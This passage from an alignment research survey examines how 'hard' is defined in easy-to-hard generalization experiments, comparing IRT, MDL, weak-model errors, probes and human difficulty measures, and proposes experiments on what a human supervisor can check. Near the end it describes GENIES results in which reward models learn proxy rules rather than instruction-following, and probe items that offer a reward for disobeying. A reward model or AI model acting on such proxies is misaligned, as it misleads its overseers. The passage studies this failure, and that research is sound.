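More elaborate versions of IRT also allow for guessing or for items that even the best models sometimes miss. Kordi and colleagues tried several and found that these versions could explain the same failures in more than one way. One version placed questions that no model had answered correctly near the middle of the difficulty scale, so the team kept the simple formula.

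Their scores are very stable. When they refitted the formula to random subsets containing a quarter, half or three-quarters of the models, the order of the questions hardly changed (rank correlations of 0.998 to 1.000). Newer models not used in the fitting also did worse on the groups with higher scores. However, many leaderboard models are modified copies of a few base models, so a random quarter of them contains much the same families as the whole set. Refitting therefore shows that the scores are precise, but it couldn't reveal a weakness that most of these models share.

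### The errors of one weaker model

An experimenter can also draw the line using a single model. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on questions with known answers and had it answer other questions. Comparing its answers with the key shows which questions are beyond it. Burns and colleagues point out that these errors depend on the question rather than occurring uniformly at random. This makes a dividing line possible, because no question would be harder than any other for a supervisor that was wrong at random 20% of the time.

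An experimenter can estimate how hard a question is for a model by sampling several answers and calculating the share that are correct. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) did this with 50 answers per question from small models and five from a larger one. Fifty answers per question are enough to label the difficulty of individual questions, but collecting that many from people is usually too expensive. Because the answers all come from one model, they measure only that model's error rate.

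### Asking a model how hard an item is

The easiest method is to show a model the item and ask for a difficulty rating. Unlike MDL, IRT and weaker-model errors, a rating doesn't require marking models' answers against a key, so an experimenter can get one for a new item or for an instruction that nobody knows how to grade. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such ratings with 21 models in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, though they also showed the models the correct answers.

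The ratings barely predicted the models' own mistakes. When a model got one question in a pair wrong and the other right, it had rated the one it missed as harder about 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Ratings therefore can't replace measuring which questions the model gets wrong.

### Whose errors set the boundary

If the supervisor is a weaker model, the instructions it cannot check are the ones it gets wrong. Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on a weak model's answers, so the training signal was wrong on exactly the questions the weak model got wrong. An experimenter with an answer key can identify these questions without human judgments. Developers also use models as judges in ordinary training, so this case arises outside experiments too.

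However, the errors have to be ones the supervisor itself makes. IRT might predict that a supervising model with an ability of 3 gets an item with a difficulty of 1 right 88% of the time, but this particular model might fail it every time. The errors also have to be errors in supervising. Burns and colleagues' benchmark questions had two possible answers, and the weak model's answer served as the label, so answering and supervising were the same task. If the weaker model instead judges another model's responses, the experimenter has to measure the errors in its judgments.

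When the supervisor is human, a model's difficulty score is only a proxy, useful to the extent that it ranks items as human judgments would. Researchers usually measure this agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

Suppose an experimenter trains on the half of the items that are easier for models. The table gives the share of those items that would be in the harder half for people, assuming that difficulty for models and difficulty for people jointly follow a normal distribution.

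| Rank correlation | Share of the "easy" half that is hard for people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.28 | 41% |
| 0.56 | 30% |
| 0.85 | 17% |

A correlation of 0.56 sounds respectable, but almost a third of the training items would still be on the wrong side.

### Leaderboard scores and human measures

Kordi and colleagues compared their IRT scores with measures that other researchers had used as proxies for human difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings, number of reasoning steps, and question or answer length. Most of the correlations were weak. The highest were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. But answer length had a correlation of −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 in MATH.

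Difficulty estimates for individual questions can be surprising. One third-grade science question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It was in the hardest of the ten groups, and two models with about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. A postgraduate question about depositing thin films was in the easiest group. Wrong answer keys could cause some such cases, but Kordi and colleagues found no systematic mislabeling in the hardest groups. In GSM8K's hardest group, they found five mislabeled questions, less than 4% of the group.

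The conclusion that models and people find different things difficult has less support from the correlations than it seems to, because none of the measures of human difficulty records whether people got the questions right. Answer length is a surface feature, and grade level mostly reflects when schools teach a topic. These measures also correlate poorly with one another, so no score could match them all. The leaderboard used only level 5 problems from MATH, so the comparison can't show whether models find level 5 harder than level 1. A fairer test would use records of how people did on the questions.

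### Comparisons with people's actual results

Li and colleagues used exam questions that organizers had tested on real test-takers. More than 300 medical students had answered each of the 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The rest came from a Cambridge English reading test and from the reading, writing and math parts of the SAT, a US college admission test.

The 21 models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with measured difficulty. The average was 0.13 on the medical questions and 0.41 on SAT math. Stronger models did not reliably do better. For example, GPT-4.1 reached 0.44, but the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34. Averaging GPT-5's ratings over several prompts, including some that told it to imagine a weak, average or strong student, raised its correlation to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging out noise, because no single role helped consistently.

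They also computed IRT difficulty from the questions that the 21 models got right and wrong. Its correlation with human difficulty ranged from 0.13 on the medical questions to 0.39 on SAT math, which is about as high as for an average model's direct ratings and lower than for the best models' ratings.

One cause is that the models had become too good. On the medical exam, three-quarters of the questions were each solved by at least 90% of the models, including 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students. Questions that every model solves get the same difficulty score, however much they differ in difficulty for people. Telling the models to answer like a weak student typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

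The opposite mismatch, where models fail questions that students find easy, was rare. On every exam, most models failed at most 1.3% of the third of questions that students found easiest. So the scores erred mainly by making items that are hard for people look easy. This is the more dangerous error when choosing training data, because it puts items that a human supervisor may judge wrongly into the easy part.

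Adding more models of the same kind is unlikely to fix this. The stronger models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the students' results, so averaging many of them would keep their shared bias. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* reviews several similar comparisons and finds that models preserve much of the human order of difficulty on some tests and much less on others. Smaller models sometimes match people better than larger ones. This gives some support to using weak models to represent people with limited ability, as Hase and colleagues did, because a model that gets everything right can't show which items are harder. But a model can fail as often as a person and still fail on different items.

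### Reading difficulty from a model's activations

A model might contain information about difficulty that its ratings don't reflect. Before a language model starts its answer, it turns the question into long lists of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights that researchers can fit to predict difficulty.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted such probes to 60 models. For problems from the AMC, a series of school mathematics competitions, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty scores based on students' results. For GSM8K, where the scores were based on models' results, the best probe reached only 0.58. However, the two sets contain different problems, so the gap might have nothing to do with whether the scores came from students or models.

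Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues avoided this problem by using both kinds of difficulty for the same AMC problems. Their probes reached 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Activations therefore predict which problems students will struggle with better than which ones the model will fail.

These numbers are much better than those for direct ratings, but the problems' vocabulary explains a large part of them. A simple predictor that used only word counts reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty. Vocabulary partly reflects topic, so sorting problems by the probe's output may partly sort them by topic. Length explained little, with a correlation of 0.15.

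When one model went from low to high reasoning effort, the correlation between its predicted difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. The model still wrote longer chains of reasoning on problems that students find hard, including problems well within its ability. Long reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a model is likely to fail.

Experimenters could use a probe to estimate difficulty for many items from a small number of human measurements. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues used 800 AMC problems to fit and select their probes, then tested them on nearly 3,000 others. An experimenter could similarly measure a supervisor's error rate on a few hundred items and fit a probe to predict it for the rest. Both probing studies instead predicted how well students *solve* problems, which is less relevant to an easy-to-hard split than how well a supervisor judges responses.

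A probe that estimates difficulty might not work on new kinds of items. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, translated AMC problems into 21 languages. Probes on a model's later layers were accurate within one language but transferred poorly to others, while probes on earlier layers transferred better but were less accurate. If a probe can become less accurate when the same mathematics problems are translated, one fitted to mathematics problems may well fail on requests to edit a contract.

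### Difficulty of answering and difficulty of judging

A high MDL or IRT score means that models have trouble producing the right answer, but a supervisor may have no trouble judging one. For example, models have long struggled with the instruction "write exactly 1,000 words", but a script can check the word count.

The need for an answer key makes this worse. Giving an instruction an IRT score requires marking responses from a great many models, which in practice means using a script. Kordi and colleagues scored IFEval, a dataset in which a program checks whether models followed instructions. One of its prompts asks for a more formal version of a research summary that avoids the words "ours" and "have". A supervisor with the same program can check for the forbidden words no matter how many models fail, but the program can't check whether the new summary is faithful to the original.

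Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied judging directly. Eight people and 17 models rated 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. For each group of judges, the researchers fitted an extended Rasch model that accounted for the quality of the summary, the strictness of the judge and the criterion. They then measured the remaining gap between actual and predicted ratings, which they call *residual hardness*. It is high where judges give erratic ratings.

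People and models agreed moderately about which summaries were good (rank correlation 0.37) but much less about which were hard to judge (0.18 for whole summaries and 0.09 when each criterion counted separately). Using only the three human experts and the larger models raised the correlation for quality to 0.69, but the correlation for difficulty on separate criteria stayed at 0.09. Models had relatively more trouble with consistency, and people with coherence.

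This is the closest evidence to the case of instructions, since "summarize this article" is an instruction, and it is evidence against using models' trouble with judging to predict people's. But residual hardness measures how erratic the ratings are, not whether the verdicts are wrong. It is also noisy, with only three to eight people per summary, and that noise would lower the correlation even if people and models struggled with the same cases. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger judges may behave differently.

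When items have known answers, experimenters can measure how hard responses are to check rather than how hard questions are to answer. They can have many models judge the same responses, mark each verdict as right or wrong, and fit the Rasch formula to those marks. Ability then means skill at judging, and difficulty means how hard a response is to judge. The estimates would still need validation against people.

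### When model estimates are worth using

Kordi and colleagues argue that human measures of difficulty are poorly suited to studying how models generalize. This is reasonable for their question, which is how training on items that models find easy affects performance on items that models find hard. A model's success rate is also useful in any easy-to-hard experiment, because if the model already solves most of the hard part before training, a good score afterward is weak evidence of what it learned from the easy part.

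Model scores can also save a great deal of human work. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, and collecting 35 ten-minute verdicts on each would take about 70,000 hours. An experimenter could instead divide the questions into ten groups by model difficulty, sample 40 at random from each group and collect ten verdicts per question, which would take about 670 hours. If false acceptances rise steadily from the easiest group to the hardest, the scores are useful, and the experimenter can draw the line where the measured human error rate passes the tolerance. The scores don't help with this supervisor if the error rate is about the same in every group.

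Experimenters can also choose models whose difficulty rankings match how people rank difficulty. Kordi and colleagues describe an earlier project, Easy2Hard-Bench, that searched for the subset of leaderboard models whose difficulty order best matched human judgments. With thousands of models to choose from, some subset will match well by luck, so the experimenter should confirm the match on items not used in the search.

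An experimenter who recalculates the difficulty scores with newer models also has to compare them with human verdicts again. Newer models solve so many items that the scores bunch together, and more reasoning can change which items a model fails. The scores can therefore shift even though, in theory, a gain in ability shared by every model leaves IRT difficulty unchanged. Without a new comparison, the boundary may move when the human supervisor's ability to judge a given response has not changed.

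## How easy-to-hard results change with the definition of "hard"

Researchers who define "hard" differently classify different items as hard, and their results disagree. Some found that training on easy items works almost as well as training on hard ones. Others found that the benefit faded, or even turned into harm, on items not much harder than those used in training. The definition of "hard" may explain some of this disagreement, but the experiments also differ in their models, training methods and measures of success.

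### Supervision Gap Recovered

A model nearly always does worse on hard items than on easy ones, so a low score on the hard part doesn't show that training on the easy part failed. Hase and colleagues therefore compare three versions of a model on the same hard test items. "Easy" is its accuracy after training on easy items, "Hard" its accuracy after training on hard items, and "Unsupervised" its accuracy with no training examples at all. *Supervision Gap Recovered* is

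SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised).

Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard items right without training, 58% after training on easy items and 60% after training on hard items. SGR is then (0.58 − 0.50) / (0.60 − 0.50) = 80%, so training on easy items achieved four-fifths of the gain from training on hard ones.

SGR becomes very unstable when the denominator is small. If training on hard items raises accuracy only from 50% to 52%, and training on easy items raises it to 51%, SGR is 50%. A one-point change in the easy-trained model's accuracy would move SGR to 0% or 100%. One of the test sets Hase and colleagues used has 603 questions, so one point is about six questions. With that many questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about two points, so chance alone could easily produce any of these SGR values.

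SGR also depends on why the untrained model does badly. On the math word problems of GSM8K, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters solved 4.8% when asked to think step by step, and 56.2% after seeing eight randomly chosen examples. Eight examples can hardly have taught it arithmetic. They presumably showed it how to set out and finish an answer, which easy examples can do about as well as hard ones. (Hase and colleagues tested this kind of explanation on two other datasets.)

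### Seven measures of difficulty

Hase and colleagues wanted to split items by how well people can label them correctly, which is close to checkability. Datasets rarely record this, so they used seven proxies: school grade, expert difficulty rating, the cognitive skill a question requires, question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, and the loss-based measure MDL. The proxies correlated only weakly with one another. Hase and colleagues left out answer length for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no trivia questions, because it would only have separated the "no" answers from the "yes" answers.

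The table gives their main results for Llama 2 70B with eight or ten examples in its prompt. ARC contains school science questions, and the MMLU questions cover science, math and computing.

| Dataset and measure | Easy part | Hard part | SGR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 3–5 | 8 | 96% (86% to 106%) |
| ARC, expert rating | 1 | 3 | 98% (62% to 134%) |
| ARC, cognitive skill | 1–2 | 4–5 | 100% (80% to 120%) |
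| MMLU, level | high school | college | 97% (38% to 156%) |
| StrategyQA, facts to combine | 1–2 | 4–5 | 72% (−21% to 165%) |
| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 2–3 | 6–11 | 79% (19% to 139%) |

The estimates all lie between 70% and 100%, but only two of the ARC results are at all precise. By the paper's test, neither the MMLU nor the StrategyQA figure differs significantly from zero. The intervals were narrower when Hase and colleagues tested on items of every difficulty, but much of that test was not hard.

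They also widened the difficulty gap between training and test questions. On college-level test questions, SGR was 74% after training on 8th-grade questions and 57% after training on 3rd-grade ones. If training gains were about as large on the college questions as on the whole MMLU set (8.5 points), the drop is about 1.4 points of accuracy, or nine questions out of 603. This weakly suggests that transfer declines as the difficulty gap grows, and other experiments give firmer evidence.

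One of their results applies to supervisors who make mistakes. They flipped some training labels at random, assuming that hard items are mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. With 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels wrong, a simple classifier trained on easy MMLU questions did better on hard ones than a classifier trained on hard questions. A real supervisor's mistakes could do more harm, because they may not be random.

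### How a poor measure of difficulty can raise SGR

If an experimenter split items into easy and hard sets at random, the two sets would be alike, so training on either would work equally well and SGR would be about 100%. A high SGR can therefore mean that models generalize well or that the measure of hardness barely separates easy items from hard ones.

A respectable measure can have the same problem. Suppose that training on truly hard items raises accuracy on such items by 10 points and does nothing for truly easy ones, and that the reverse holds for training on truly easy items. The true SGR is then zero. Now suppose the experimenter's measure puts 30% of the items on the wrong side, as a correlation of 0.56 with true difficulty would. If gains are proportional to the share of matching training items, the "easy" training set adds 3 points on truly hard test items and 7 points on truly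 easy ones. The "hard" training set does the opposite. The "hard" test set is 70% truly hard, so the gains on it are

- easy training: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 points
- hard training: 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8 points

SGR comes out at 72%, although nothing transferred from truly easy items to truly hard ones.

Hase and colleagues found that accuracy fell as items got harder under every measure except answer length in MMLU, so the measures sort items better than chance. For most measures, they also dropped the items of middling difficulty, which should reduce the number misclassified as easy or hard. But measures that correlate weakly with one another can't all sort items accurately by the same underlying difficulty, and the results don't show which of them, if any, sorts items by what a supervisor can judge.

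### Competition levels

Sun and colleagues split MATH into easy problems (levels 1 to 3) and hard problems (levels 4 and 5). Their overall scores combine the two, so the table gives only the accuracy of their smaller, seven-billion-parameter model on the hard problems. The reinforcement learning started from the model trained to imitate solutions to the easy problems, and rewarded correct final answers.

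| Training method | Trained on levels 1–3 | Trained on levels 4–5 | Trained on all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions | 12.2% | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.1% | 9.2% | 10.7% |

With imitation, training on easy problems and training on hard problems worked almost equally well. The percentages imply 262 hard test problems, so the difference between 12.2% and 13.0% is two problems. With reinforcement learning, training on hard problems made the model worse at them, probably because it solved too few to earn useful rewards.

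If we take 12.2% as the baseline for the reinforcement learning results, SGR is (14.1 − 12.2) / (9.2 − 12.2) = −63%. Easy training was the only version that helped, but SGR is negative because the hard-trained model scored below the baseline. Sun and colleagues chose not to report a measure like SGR because easy-trained models sometimes beat models trained on all levels. SGR compares easy training with hard training, but hard items can be poor training material even when their labels are perfect.

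Their main claim is that models that judge solutions (evaluators) generalize from easy problems to hard ones better than models that write solutions (generators). They trained both on levels 1 to 3 and combined them by weighted voting, which adds up the evaluator's scores for all solutions that reach the same answer. Suppose nine sampled solutions answer 6 and seven answer 12. An ordinary vote picks 6. If the evaluator gives the first group an average score of 0.2 and the second 0.7, the totals are 1.8 and 4.9, so the weighted vote picks 12. Weighted voting beat ordinary voting by more on the hard problems than on the easy ones.

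The same approach helped with programming, which is closer to following instructions because a program has to do what its description asks. Sun and colleagues trained an evaluator on introductory problems and used it to choose among 16 programs from a larger model (34 billion parameters). On interview-level problems, a single sampled program passed every test 3.3% of the time, while the program the evaluator chose did so 10.7% of the time. The gain on competition problems was smaller, from 0% to 3% (three of 100 problems).

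The evaluator helped less when its scores were the reward for attempts at level 4 and 5 problems whose answers were withheld. Accuracy on those levels was 14.9%, compared with 14.1% for the model trained only on easy problems with their answers. This reinforcement learning result is therefore weaker evidence for transfer to hard problems than the results from choosing among many solutions.

### Chess puzzles rated by people's results

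Burns and colleagues used chess puzzles from the website Lichess, which rates both puzzles and players. Each attempt counts as a game between them, so a puzzle gains rating points when it defeats a player. In the standard Elo system,

P(player solves puzzle) = 1 / (1 + 10^((puzzle rating − player rating)/400)).

A player rated 1200 has about a 1% chance against a puzzle rated 2000. The formula that gives this probability is the Rasch formula from item response theory in different units, with people as the test-takers.

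Models trained on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which varied between 800 and 1300, beat untrained models on the test set as a whole. On hard puzzles, defined as those rated above 2000, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones or slightly worse. If training on hard puzzles would have helped, SGR on those puzzles is about zero or slightly negative.

The benefit extended somewhat beyond the training difficulty, often to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. Whether this counts as easy-to-hard generalization depends on the cutoff for "hard" as well as the measure of difficulty. If Burns and colleagues had called puzzles rated 1400 to 1500 hard, they could have reported success with the same models.

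Training also has less room to help in chess, because the models had already seen many games and played fairly well without it. The ratings are flawed too, since they apply to the whole sequence of moves, but the models had to predict only the first.

Burns and colleagues tried two further definitions on language tasks, mostly questions with two possible answers. In one, an item's difficulty was the size of the smallest model that answered it correctly, provided all larger models did too. Including harder items in training generally raised accuracy, although large models often did well after training on easy ones. In the other, GPT-4 picked the easier question from each pair it compared. Training on the 30% or 50% ranked easiest gave very good results.

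This is close to a fair comparison of the definitions, because the models belonged to the same family and the tasks overlapped. But the cutoffs weren't matched, and the smallest-model experiment used test items of every difficulty, while the GPT-4 experiment was meant to use hard ones. Burns and colleagues also note that GPT-4's rankings may be noisy, which could make generalization look better than it is, as in the invented case above.

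### Ten difficulty groups

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi and colleagues used seven Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on one of ten groups of questions, ordered by IRT difficulty, and tested it on the other nine. They report how much fine-tuning changed accuracy.

Gains were largest for groups close in difficulty to the training group. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the largest model tested improved on the easier groups after training on the easiest one, but the improvement quickly faded in the harder half of the questions. Some combinations of training and test groups scored below the untrained baseline. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions made the model worse on easy ones.

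Two of the other datasets gave different results. On GSM8K, training on one group helped the Qwen models on other groups but mostly did not help the Llama models. On ARC, almost no training group changed accuracy on any test group.

The near-zero gain that Kordi and colleagues found on ARC can be consistent with the SGR of nearly 100% that Hase and colleagues found there, because in both studies it made little difference whether the training questions were easy or hard. In Hase and colleagues' study, a Llama model improved from 85.9% to 91.8% on the whole of ARC after seeing examples, so easy and hard examples both produced a visible gain. Kordi and colleagues started from models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, which left little to gain from either.

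We also cannot calculate a proper SGR from the ten-group results. That would require a model trained on some questions from a hard group and tested on others from the same group. Kordi and colleagues trained each model on all the questions in its group, so they left out tests of a model on its own group.

The falls below the baseline may have causes other than difficulty. Accuracy dropped for every model when Kordi and colleagues trained on the solutions that come with MATH, which suggests that an unfamiliar style of answer can lower accuracy at any difficulty. They replaced these solutions with correct ones that models had written themselves. Some of the smaller falls could also be chance, because one question in an ARC group of 117 changes accuracy by almost a percentage point, and each dataset and model has 90 combinations of training and test groups.

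Kordi and colleagues also tried the instructions in IFEval. Each group had fewer than 55 training examples, the models did not meaningfully learn, and the results showed no consistent pattern. This is disappointing because a clear result on IFEval would have applied to ordinary instructions better than one on science questions.

### Results from 2026

In newer experiments, the training method seems to matter at least as much as the definition of difficulty. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used the MATH levels again, but trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a problem and rewards those that are better than the group's average. If every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29.0% of level 4 problems after training on levels 1 to 3, compared with 24.9% after training on all levels.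 Training on an equally large random selection of problems gave even worse results than training on the full set, so shorter training doesn't explain the difference.

Kordi and colleagues review an earlier GRPO experiment by Pikus, Tiwari and Ye in which training on the *hardest* examples worked best. In that experiment, difficulty meant difficulty for models, while the MATH levels are human labels. This difference in definition could explain the reversal, since a model may still sometimes solve a problem that is relatively hard for it. But the two experiments also differ in other ways.

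*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) kept the definition of "hard" fixed and varied the training method. It trained models on small graph problems, with at most 14 nodes and edges in total, and tested them on larger ones. Every method improved accuracy on the larger problems except plain supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given answers. Kordi and colleagues used only plain supervised fine-tuning, so their weak transfer may be partly due to the method. The method can't fully explain it, because Hase and colleagues also fine-tuned models on given answers and still found an SGR of at least 70% on three of their four datasets.

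In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a model wrote its own answers and learned from a teacher model's feedback on them. Training on grade-school problems and training on extremely difficult ones led to final average scores less than two points apart, though a broad mixture of difficulties generally did better than either. These averages don't show how much the grade-school problems helped with the hardest test questions.

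The amount of training data may matter as well. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides a model's test error into two parts. The first comes from the mismatch between training and test items, and is large when the training items are too easy. The second comes from learning from limited data, and is larger for hard items because they may require bigger changes to the model. This second part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training items, so the best training items should get harder as the amount of data grows.

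That fits the success of Hase and colleagues with ten easy examples, and the chess results, where training on tens of thousands of easy puzzles did not improve performance on hard ones. However, Sun and colleagues used large training sets for programming and mathematics, and easy data still did better in several comparisons, so the amount of data can't explain all the results.

Some newer work also measures generalization differently. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) subtracts accuracy on harder problems from accuracy on the difficulties used in training. In the worked SGR case, a model that scored 85% on easy items and 58% on hard ones would have a gap of 27 points, which looks like poor generalization even though its SGR is 80%. Part of the gap reflects the difficulty of the harder problems rather than a failure to generalize.

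### What the disagreement does and doesn't show

The four main experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| Experiment | Basis of the split | Models | Training data | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | seven measures, two or three groups | Llama 2 and others, up to about 70 billion parameters | 8 or 10 examples in a prompt, or 160 for fine-tuning | untrained and hard-trained models |
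| Sun and colleagues | competition level, two groups | math and code models, 7 and 34 billion parameters | thousands of problems | mostly models trained on all levels |
| Burns and colleagues, chess | human Elo rating, wide gap between groups | GPT-4 family | 25,000 or 50,000 puzzles | untrained models and models trained on all puzzles |
| Kordi and colleagues | IRT score, ten groups | instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama, 1 to 14 billion parameters | about 75 to 1,200 questions | untrained models |

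Kordi and colleagues give three reasons why their conclusion is less optimistic than that of earlier work: they measured difficulty for models rather than people, used ten groups, and covered more kinds of task. All three are plausible. Human measures would mix questions that are easy for models with ones that are hard for them, and the arithmetic above shows how much this can raise SGR. But they changed all three at once, along with the models and the baseline, so we can't tell from their results how much the definition contributed.

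In these experiments, transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty between training and testing grows, whether difficulty is measured by school grade, chess rating or IRT score, although the evidence from school grades is thin. The results differ mainly in how quickly transfer weakens, and no common scale exists for comparing the gap between 3rd grade and college with the gap between the second and ninth IRT groups.

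All of these models are also old. A current model would solve nearly all of GSM8K before any training, so SGR's denominator would be tiny.

### Whether anyone measured what a supervisor could check

None of these experiments measured how well people could judge responses to the easy and hard items. What they measured instead varies from split to split:

- For school grade, expert rating, cognitive skill, length and reasoning steps, Hase and colleagues used properties of the questions. Nobody tested a supervisor.
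- For MDL, Hase and colleagues meant the small models to stand for people who cannot label hard problems, but they did not use them as supervisors.
- For the MATH levels, nobody measured how often people misjudge solutions. Human annotators had in fact judged individual steps in solutions to MATH problems, and Sun and colleagues used only the judgments from levels 1 to 3.
- Chess ratings rest on people's results, but at solving puzzles. A weak player with a chess program could check a move in a puzzle rated 2000 within seconds.
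- The smallest-model split of Burns and colleagues does follow a supervisor's competence, because models of those sizes served as their weak supervisors. The supervisor was a model, however, and their GPT-4 ranking did not measure any supervisor.
- IRT scores summarize the answers of thousands of models, none of which supervised anything.

Every hard item also had a known answer. People had supplied reliable labels for the question-answering datasets. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, for which almost no amount of human effort would produce a reliable label. Kordi and colleagues give a similar warning about fields where reliable labels are hard to get. These experiments therefore show what happens when researchers withhold labels that exist.

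### Isolating the definition

To find out how much the definition matters, an experimenter has to split the same items in two ways and keep everything else fixed. Suppose there are 10,000 items, and each has both a measured supervisor error rate and an IRT score. The experimenter splits them at the midpoint of each measure. If the two splits disagree about 30% of the items, the result is:

| | Easy for models | Hard for models |
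|---|---|---|
| **Easy for the supervisor** | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| **Hard for the supervisor** | 1,500 | 3,500 |

The experimenter sets aside 1,500 of the items that are hard by both measures and uses them for every test. The experimenter then trains copies of one model by the same method, each on 1,500 items that are easy for the supervisor, 1,500 that are easy for models, or 1,500 of the remaining items that are hard by both measures. An untrained copy is the baseline. "Unsupervised" and "Hard" therefore have the same values under both definitions, so any difference in SGR beyond chance comes from which items the experimenter called easy.

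The two easy sets would come from pools that share 70% of their items, so training on them might give similar results even if the definition matters. For a clearer comparison, the experimenter could train one copy on the 1,500 items that only the supervisor finds easy and another on the 1,500 that only models find easy. If the two copies do equally well on the test, the conflict between the published results probably has another cause. The experimenter could then vary the number of groups and the training method, one at a time.

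In the first round, all the training labels should be correct, as they were when Burns and colleagues compared difficulty cutoffs, so that the copies differ only in the items they were trained on. In a second round, the experimenter could replace the correct labels with the supervisor's own. Many of the items that only models find easy would then be labeled wrong, as they would be in a developer's training data.

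Measuring supervisor error rates on 10,000 items would cost far too much if each item needed 35 human verdicts, so a first version could use a weaker model as the supervisor. A chess experiment would also be cheap, since people have already rated the puzzles and only the models' attempts would need to be collected. However, it would compare how hard the puzzles are for people and for models to solve, without measuring how hard the solutions are to check.

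## Testing whether a split tracks supervisor competence or topic and format

Suppose an experimenter puts short arithmetic problems in the easy part of a split and requests to summarize long contracts in the hard part. The supervisor judges the arithmetic reliably and the summaries badly, so the split fits the definition of checkability. A model trains on the arithmetic and then writes poor summaries. Perhaps what it learned doesn't extend to instructions its supervisor can't judge, or perhaps arithmetic is poor preparation for summarizing contracts, no matter who supervises. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every item beyond the supervisor's competence also differs from the arithmetic in subject, length and layout.

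Good summaries would be just as hard to interpret. The model may have been able to write them before training, or it may have learned a general habit, such as answering directly, that happens to improve summaries. A developer wants to apply the result to other instructions that the supervisor can't check, and those may have nothing to do with contracts.

### High accuracy without instruction-following

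Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 pairs of datasets to study how reward models trained on one kind of instruction generalize to another. For each item, the reward model picks which of two responses follows an instruction better, so guessing gives 50%. Their main model was LLaMA-30B, which is now very old.

Six of the pairs go from easy to hard, covering general instructions, school science, mathematics, programming, ranking puzzles and Raven's matrices (puzzles that ask for the missing piece of a visual pattern). Difficulty here means how few English speakers can evaluate the task, which is closer to checkability than any of the measures Hase and colleagues used. However, Clymer and colleagues don't report counting these people. Even a count wouldn't show what a particular supervisor can judge, since a specialist may easily evaluate a task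 that few other people can.

After training on easy Raven's matrices, the reward model judged much harder ones with 75% accuracy. To compare results across datasets, Clymer and colleagues use *differential elicitation*:

DE = (S − Z) / T.

S is accuracy on the target items after training on the other dataset. Z is the accuracy of an untrained rule that picks the response with the higher average probability per token under the original model. T is the accuracy the model can reach by training on target items. If training raises accuracy from 64% to 81% and the model can reach 95%, DE is (0.81 − 0.64) / 0.95, or about 0.18. That was the DE for training on easy general instructions and testing on hard ones. For programming, DE was −0.06, so after training on easy programs the reward model judged hard ones slightly less accurately than the untrained rule did.

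In some pairs, the training and test subjects were completely different. A reward model trained on Python problems reached 84% on questions about US history (an appendix gives 90%). The model may have learned to recognize when a response follows an instruction, whatever the subject. Clymer and colleagues tested this with probing datasets, in which following the instruction conflicts with something else the model might have learned to prefer. In one of them, the instruction forbids something but includes an offer of $100 for doing it.

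| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy within the model's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | instructions that ask for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 95.2% |
| Python problems | questions that invite common misconceptions | 58.8% | 93.9% |
| Mathematics | instructions that mention a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 91.9% |
| Raven's matrices | problems on which people make typical reasoning errors | 13.2% | 100% |

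The last column shows that the model could make these judgments when trained on similar items. It had therefore learned a rule other than "prefer the response that follows the instruction", one that happened to work well on US history. Likewise, a high score in an easy-to-hard experiment can't show which rule the model learned unless the hard part contains items on which the two rules disagree.

Some of the success may have come from text that was easy to predict. Across the dataset pairs, accuracy after training had a correlation of 0.7 with the accuracy of the untrained rule, which picks the more probable response. The trained reward model picked the more probable response on 70% of test items but the correct response on only 66%.

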